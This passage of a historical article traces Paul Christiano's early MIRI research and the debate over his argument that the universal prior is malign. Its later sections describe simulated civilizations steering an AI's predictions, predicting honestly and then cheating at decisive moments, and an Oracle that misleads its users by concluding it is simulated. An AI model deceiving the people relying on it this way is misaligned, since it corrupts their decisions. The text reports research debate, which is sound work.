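| 3–24 April 2013 | Several open problems, including reflection | 12 |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Decision theory | 11 |
| 14–20 December 2013 | The Löbian obstacle and probabilistic logic | 13 |
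| 3–11 May 2014 | Various problems in Friendly AI | 9 |
| 26–28 August 2016 | Machine learning and AI safety | 11 |

He also worked on these problems between meetings. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) credits him, Fallenstein and others with research that contributed to the results of the December workshop. He is then absent from the list for more than two years, a period that overlaps with his move to Medium and his shift to studying systems that act on human approval. He next appears in August 2016, at a workshop on machine learning. In November 2017 MIRI held a workshop on how its research agenda related to "Paul Christiano's research", which by then was a separate program.

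Christiano presented the work on truth at Harvard on 15 October 2013, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013). Muehlhauser's review gives the date as 13 October, but that was a Sunday, so 15 October is more likely.

His next report dealt with an assumption behind the 2013 result. Coherent probabilities require a reasoner to be certain of every theorem, however long its proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no real reasoner has it. In "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics", which MIRI announced on 23 June 2014 in *New report* (2014), Christiano proposed a practical algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences and updating them on evidence. The hard part was relaxing the consistency requirement enough for a limited reasoner to meet it while still being able to draw useful conclusions.

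He also used the framework to show how physical observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. For instance, someone who sees three calculators give the same answer to a long multiplication has good reason to believe the answer without working it out themselves. MIRI presented the report as a broader look at probability and knowledge before Christiano returned to the topics of reflection and truth.

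Others took up the same problem. Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, describes a February 2015 meeting where four people discussed the report and two related texts. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* explains how its researchers later split the problem in two. One part is to notice logical relationships. For example, a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The other part is to learn from frequencies, so that if 90 percent of similar claims have turned out true, a reasoner who can't check the next one gives it a probability of 90 percent.

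### The strategy conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to question them about MIRI's strategy. Christiano was not there, but his work came up repeatedly. Near the beginning of the 62-page edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky asked, "What exactly is Paul doing?" Muehlhauser answered that Christiano was developing the mathematics from the November 2012 workshop and turning it into a journal article. Karnofsky wanted to know whether such work was likely to make the arrival of AI go better, and whether MIRI was trying to reach the right people.

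Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, doubted both. He did not think AI researchers generally regarded reflection as an important problem, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. In the summary MIRI (2014) published in January, he added that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical ones are unlikely to scale to human-level AI.

Yudkowsky replied that a statistical guarantee holds only while conditions stay the same. An AI might make people happy in ten thousand tests because that is its only way to make them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such a crude picture of the world would never become powerful. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example understands the difference between happiness and smiles, and its programmers have misread its goal. The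 example answers their objection but doesn't show that logic is the remedy.

He didn't want to describe the world in logic either, calling it a bad fit. Near-certainty mattered to him particularly when an AI changes its own code, because a mistake then could distort every later version. Steinhardt was closer to right about which methods would matter. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out, Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

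Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Steinhardt had attended the April workshop but still believed that MIRI thought it had to overcome the Löbian obstacle before it could build a safe AI. Yudkowsky said that the obstacle might never come up in a real AI, but that it was useful because it was precise enough for other people to work on. When asked what a way around it might look like, he named Christiano's theory first. He was intrigued by Christiano's view that the undefinability of truth is "an artifact of demanding infinite precision".

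Yudkowsky was much harder on Christiano's other idea. Yudkowsky had his own version of value extrapolation, called coherent extrapolated volition, and he complained that Christiano still thought a good model of it was to ask what a person in a room would conclude a hundred years later. Yudkowsky thought the problems with that model showed that Christiano had started from the wrong question, and he used it as an example of how people invent theories of Friendly AI without trying to break them. Steinhardt thought this was unfair. He had talked to Christiano, who "definitely didn't think that his thing was the solution" and had offered it as an interesting proposal with many problems. In the LessWrong announcement, Christiano told readers they wouldn't want to run such an AI, which supports Steinhardt's account.

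Later in the meeting, Steinhardt said he would like MIRI to study a question he had heard from Christiano, which was how an AI with unlimited computing power could find out which utility function it is supposed to adopt. This was the question behind Christiano's blog post. Steinhardt, who had criticized MIRI's mathematics, was far more excited about it than about the Löbian obstacle, the problem behind Christiano's paper. Yudkowsky was willing to write up problems like the one Steinhardt suggested, but had none as precise as the Löbian obstacle.

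They also disagreed about how much work MIRI had to do before academics could help. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description of a problem in English would be enough, while Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50 to 80 percent of it first. In a follow-up conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural and communication differences were keeping other researchers away, and that he would start from badly engineered software and the spread of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser conceded part of this in his review of 2013. Leading researchers most often complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal enough or not clear enough. Only three of the year's 35 workshop participants held a faculty post.

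After the meeting, MIRI still faced the charge that it expected AI to resemble a theorem-prover. In a later reply to Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher wrote that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do.

### Papers and posts

Christiano's work on logic came out as papers through MIRI, and his simulated-human proposal as a post on Ordinary Ideas. The two had some of the same readers, since Yudkowsky asked for comments on the 2013 draft to go to LessWrong, where people were also discussing the post. But no known source shows that Christiano tried out the reflection idea on the blog before he brought it to Berkeley, or that either paper developed from a post.

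The AI in the 2012 essay has to form sensible beliefs about U, a mathematical object that it can't calculate, and the 2014 report is about how a limited reasoner could form such beliefs. Whether Christiano had the essay in mind when he wrote the report is not documented.

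## The argument that the universal prior can be manipulated, 2011 to 2016

The 2012 proposal defines a person as the shortest program that reproduces recorded data about that person. Four months before posting it, Christiano described in *Hazards for formal specifications* (15 December 2011) how such a definition can pick out something other than the person.

But a program that contains only a person's brain has to specify an enormous amount of detail. The universe that produced the brain may be simpler to specify, if a few laws and a simple starting state are enough. A program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs, so the shortest program might simulate the universe from its beginning and then point to the person's location. It might even describe an outsider with a much larger computer who is simulating the whole experiment and can interfere with it.

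Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates the problem with four programs that predict what someone will type next:

- One simulates the person and the immediate surroundings.
- Another simulates the whole Earth.
- Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and finds the person in it.
- The last simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and copies what the simulated person types.

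Xu thinks the program for the whole universe may well be shorter than the two local ones, even though locating one typist in a universe takes a long description. The last program could be even shorter, depending on how simple the other universe is. To show that an indirect program can be the shortest, Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python has a command that runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything is to type that one command with its letters repeated and put an ordinary program in quotation marks.

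A program that simulates our whole universe would be awkward for the 2012 proposal, because it has no obvious place to feed the person a different environment. A program with an outsider in it would be dangerous, and collecting more data about the person wouldn't necessarily help, because the outsider could reproduce all of it accurately and interfere only when the simulated person enters a utility function.

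Others were thinking along similar lines. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky and others last updated on 9 March 2016, credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, narrower idea, that a friendly AI could use simulations to influence an unfriendly one. Early versions of the entry called the problem "Christiano's Hack". Christiano objected to the name in the comments because he thought several people had seen the issue before he wrote about it. He also said he didn't think the problem was "the place to focus for now", and sympathized with AI researchers who regarded it as a distraction.

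### The argument of the 2016 post

In *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano imagined that someone in 2020 connects a camera to an AI that uses the universal prior to predict the camera's output. People base economically important decisions on these predictions. The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and outputs what the camera records. This program is fairly long because it has to specify one device on one planet and how that device turns light into digits. Christiano argued that a very different kind of program could compete with it.

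Christiano began from the premise that some short programs simulate universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. He guessed that a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, needs only two to four internal states to run a universe rich enough for life.

Intelligent life then probably arises in some of these universes and spreads until it controls most of what happens there. The program doesn't have to describe the inhabitants, because they appear when it runs.

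If the inhabitants of a universe discover that its physics is very simple, they can infer that it has a noticeable weight in the universal prior, and that by controlling its output they could influence people elsewhere who rely on the prior. Some may want to do so. The argument works even if few civilizations try this. If one in a thousand does, the effect is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to the program's length.

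They also have to guess where a program would read digits out of their universe. In a grid that starts with a single live cell, that cell's position is easy to describe, so it is a good place to leave a message. They can use many such places at once.

To gain influence, the inhabitants must first predict correctly. They look for places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, work out what the sensor there will record, and send exactly that. At the decisive moment they send something else. A program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts well. As Xu points out, nobody has to write the cheating into the program, because the inhabitants come up with it themselves.

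The remaining premise is that such programs may together outweigh the intended one. The intended program has to single out one camera from everything in the universe. The inhabitants consider only sensors that matter, and they favour those used by people whose version of the prior gives the inhabitants' own universe a high weight. Writers on the subject call this advantage the anthropic update. In a later discussion, Christiano said that if one string in a quadrillion is important, for example, the inhabitants save about 50 bits by ignoring the rest. He thought their initial share of the prior could exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which he called "an absurdly high number", though they have to divide that share among all the sensors they target.

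### A worked example

Suppose the intended program is 1,000 bits long and a rival program, with inhabitants who want to interfere, is 980 bits long. The rival starts with 2^20, or about a million, times the weight. This ratio stays the same as long as both predict correctly. If they are the only programs left when they first disagree, the AI gives the intended prediction a probability of about one in a million. The next digit from the camera then permanently rules out the rival, but people may already have acted on the false prediction.

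The AI can make at most 1,000 errors of this kind, however long it runs. Each time it gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, the total weight of the surviving programs falls by at least half, and that total can never drop below the weight of the intended program, which is 2^(−1000). This is a strong guarantee for ordinary forecasting, but it is much less reassuring if an adversary chooses when the errors occur.

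In the Arbital comments, Christiano also distinguished between an AI that makes a few errors of this kind and one that makes tens of thousands. A few errors do limited damage if people correct them, though even a few could be serious if they occurred in every prediction system at once. An AI might make tens of thousands if it was sure enough that it was in a simulation. He considered that a failure of learning, since an AI that has wrongly expected the simulators to intervene a hundred times should notice the pattern.

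Xu's guesses suggest that a 20-bit advantage is realistic. He thinks a civilization could focus on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, which is worth 20 to 30 bits, and on one in a thousand decisions, which is worth another 10. He also estimates the rival's size at 10 to 1,000 bytes. Programmers who compete to write very short code have fitted the Game of Life into as little as 6 bytes, depending on the language. Adding 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule for reading the output brings the total to about 16. By comparison, Xu thinks it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of the prior.

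These numbers make the argument plausible but can't settle it. Only the difference between the two lengths matters, and none of the estimates is anywhere near accurate to 20 bits, which is two and a half bytes.

### Whether the inhabitants could control the output

A critic argued in a long reply to the 2016 post that the inhabitants cannot know how their actions affect the output. In the critic's version, a Turing machine computes the universe on one set of tapes and writes its output on a separate tape that nothing in the universe can read. For every machine that writes 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes 0. A small machine with ten internal states has 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings, for 3^80 combinations. Guessing the right one takes about 127 bits, far more than the 20 in the example.

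Christiano replied that the intended program has the same problem, because very few ways of reading digits out of our universe produce a particular camera's record. He described a civilization that uses a tiny part of its resources on many attempts to be read, such as unusual high-energy experiments or huge structures that a simple reading rule might detect, without ever learning whether any of them works. He was confident that such a civilization would match far more reading rules than a camera whose builders had never considered this.

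The critic was not persuaded, and thought the story worked only if the inhabitants replaced sensible behaviour with lucky guesses at every step. Christiano's reply does show that the 127 bits are not simply a disadvantage for the rival, since the intended program needs a similar number. But his confidence depends on comparing two extremely small fractions that neither side calculated.

### Whether they could compute enough

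LessWrong has a topic page for the debate, abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments*, which lists ten posts published between June 2018 and April 2025. In one of them, a question posted on 27 August 2024, the user nostalgebraist argues that because no computer can calculate the universal prior, the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't simulate anyone who uses it exactly. At best they can study people who use an approximation. But a useful approximation has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. Although the inhabitants can influence the universal prior itself, they therefore have little influence on the approximations people use.

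Nostalgebraist also saw a problem with self-reference. To find out how the prior treats their universe, the inhabitants would have to simulate people who are simulating the inhabitants. Such a simulation always runs more slowly than the original. It would reach the moment when someone reads the inhabitants' output only after that moment had passed for the inhabitants themselves.

One reply was that the inhabitants can reason about the people they want to influence without simulating them in full. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which of them the government will trust without building a copy of the government. A chess program can play well by calculating a few moves ahead and assuming that both players move at random after that. Nostalgebraist answered that small inaccuracies sometimes change the result completely. The layer of air that clings to an aircraft wing is very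 thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The defenders gave good reasons to expect that approximate reasoning would be enough, but they had no mathematical model with which to show it.

Another possible remedy is a prior that penalizes slow programs. In one version, called the speed prior, each doubling of the running time reduces a program's weight about as much as one extra bit of length. A program that needs 2^40 times as many steps as its competitor loses 40 bits, which would more than cancel the advantage in the example. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, written in 2017 or earlier as a follow-up to Christiano's post, is pessimistic about this remedy because a hypothesis can contain a short, fast argument that aliens are probably controlling the data, without simulating them. A commenter doubted this, because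 the program would still need to work out what the aliens want it to predict.

There may also be nobody for the manipulators to deceive. In the discussion of the 2024 question, nostalgebraist pointed out that the civilizations able to manipulate the prior might also be its users, and would all be better off if none of them manipulated it. Xu had considered a similar possibility, that manipulation achieves nothing because everyone distrusts the prior and nobody uses it. This would not hold if some civilization had so much computing power that it began to rely on a close approximation of the prior as soon as it discovered the idea, before anyone had noticed the danger.

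### Matolcsi's simpler argument

The argument may not need the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes an honest AI, called an Oracle, that predicts the results of decisions. In the example, humans are disputing territory with aliens. They ask the Oracle whether their president will approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in. All the ordinary evidence favours war.

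The Oracle, however, reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, and that some civilization may have done so millions of times. It concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations. It also concludes that the simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than the humans', and would show it a satisfied president only if the humans gave in. It therefore predicts that giving in will please the president. The simulators have thus changed a decision in the real world without touching the real Oracle. Christiano's version replaces the millions of simulations with a single one that has a very short description.

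Matolcsi blames the humans' question more than the Oracle, because they asked for a probability when they should have considered how much depends on their decision in a simulation and in the real world. Suppose there is a 99.9 percent chance that they are in a simulation, where the right choice is worth 1, and a 0.1 percent chance that they are in the real world, where it is worth a million. The real world contributes 1,000 to the expected value and the simulation only 0.999, so they should act as if their world is real.

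This remedy works for an AI that already knows what is valuable. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* noted that an AI may have to learn its utility function by observing a human, and whoever controls its predictions about the human then also controls its utility function. The AI in the 2012 proposal would be in this position. Xu makes a similar point about a "hail mary", Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct a goal for the entire future. Such an important decision would attract every civilization able to interfere, and the resulting goal would probably be one of theirs.

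In a review posted under Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy had also argued that the danger goes beyond Solomonoff's prior. She expected it to threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Matolcsi was less worried and conceded that probably "none of this matters in the real world", at least in the medium term, because relying on an Oracle is dangerous for more ordinary reasons.

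### Wyeth's change of mind

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why Wyeth, a former sceptic, came to take the argument more seriously. Wyeth used to think that reasoning from the universal prior was simply correct, so if the prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should do the same, and this would not count as an attack. Conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, especially with Sam Eisenstat, changed this view.

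Wyeth now thinks the prior leaves out something that people know. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it, but Solomonoff's hypotheses don't assume this. Under them, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The intended program therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to something that makes decisions. Wyeth calls the universe that uses the prior Predictoria and the one that interferes Adversaria. The inhabitants of Adversaria only care about decision makers, so a program that simulates them includes most of this information without extra bits. The remaining question is whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to describe than our sensor's location. Wyeth couldn't tell, but thought the location could not take many more bits than the laws.

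The argument still requires Adversaria to be simple and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants to care about other universes. Life must also evolve there fairly quickly, because specifying a very late moment may take too many bits. Xu is less concerned about this, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions. That helps if the inhabitants can wait for a moment that is easy to describe, but most large numbers take about as many bits to specify as they have binary digits.

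Adversaria may also have to coordinate with rivals that want different things. Xu suggests that if a hundred civilizations are equally strong, each could interfere with 1 percent probability and would get a hundredth of the influence on average. But they would have to predict one another well enough to keep to such an arrangement, and Wyeth thinks this may be difficult.

Adversaria's position also weakens over time, because every important moment that passes without interference is evidence that nobody will interfere. Wyeth found no obvious flaw in the argument's logic, but guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and was unsure whether the question matters for AI alignment.

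### From an obstacle to a subject of its own

In 2011, Christiano treated the problem as an obstacle to one task, defining a human being mathematically. His 2016 post applies the same concern to any prediction made with the universal prior. He was therefore using Ordinary Ideas to develop earlier ideas, not just to publish isolated notes. Of the three well-documented posts, the 2016 post seems to have led to the most discussion.

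Many readers encountered the argument secondhand. Christiano later wrote that the original was unclear and that he thought most people gave up on it. Xu's 2020 essay added examples and answers to common objections, though Xu wrote that very little of it was original. It has the highest score of the ten posts on LessWrong's topic page. Others applied the idea to practical machine learning. According to Xu, Christiano himself used roughly the same argument to claim that the prior implicit in neural networks is likely to generalize catastrophically. When abramdemski last edited the topic page, on 7 February 2026, it still defined the subject as "Variations on Paul Christiano's argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign."
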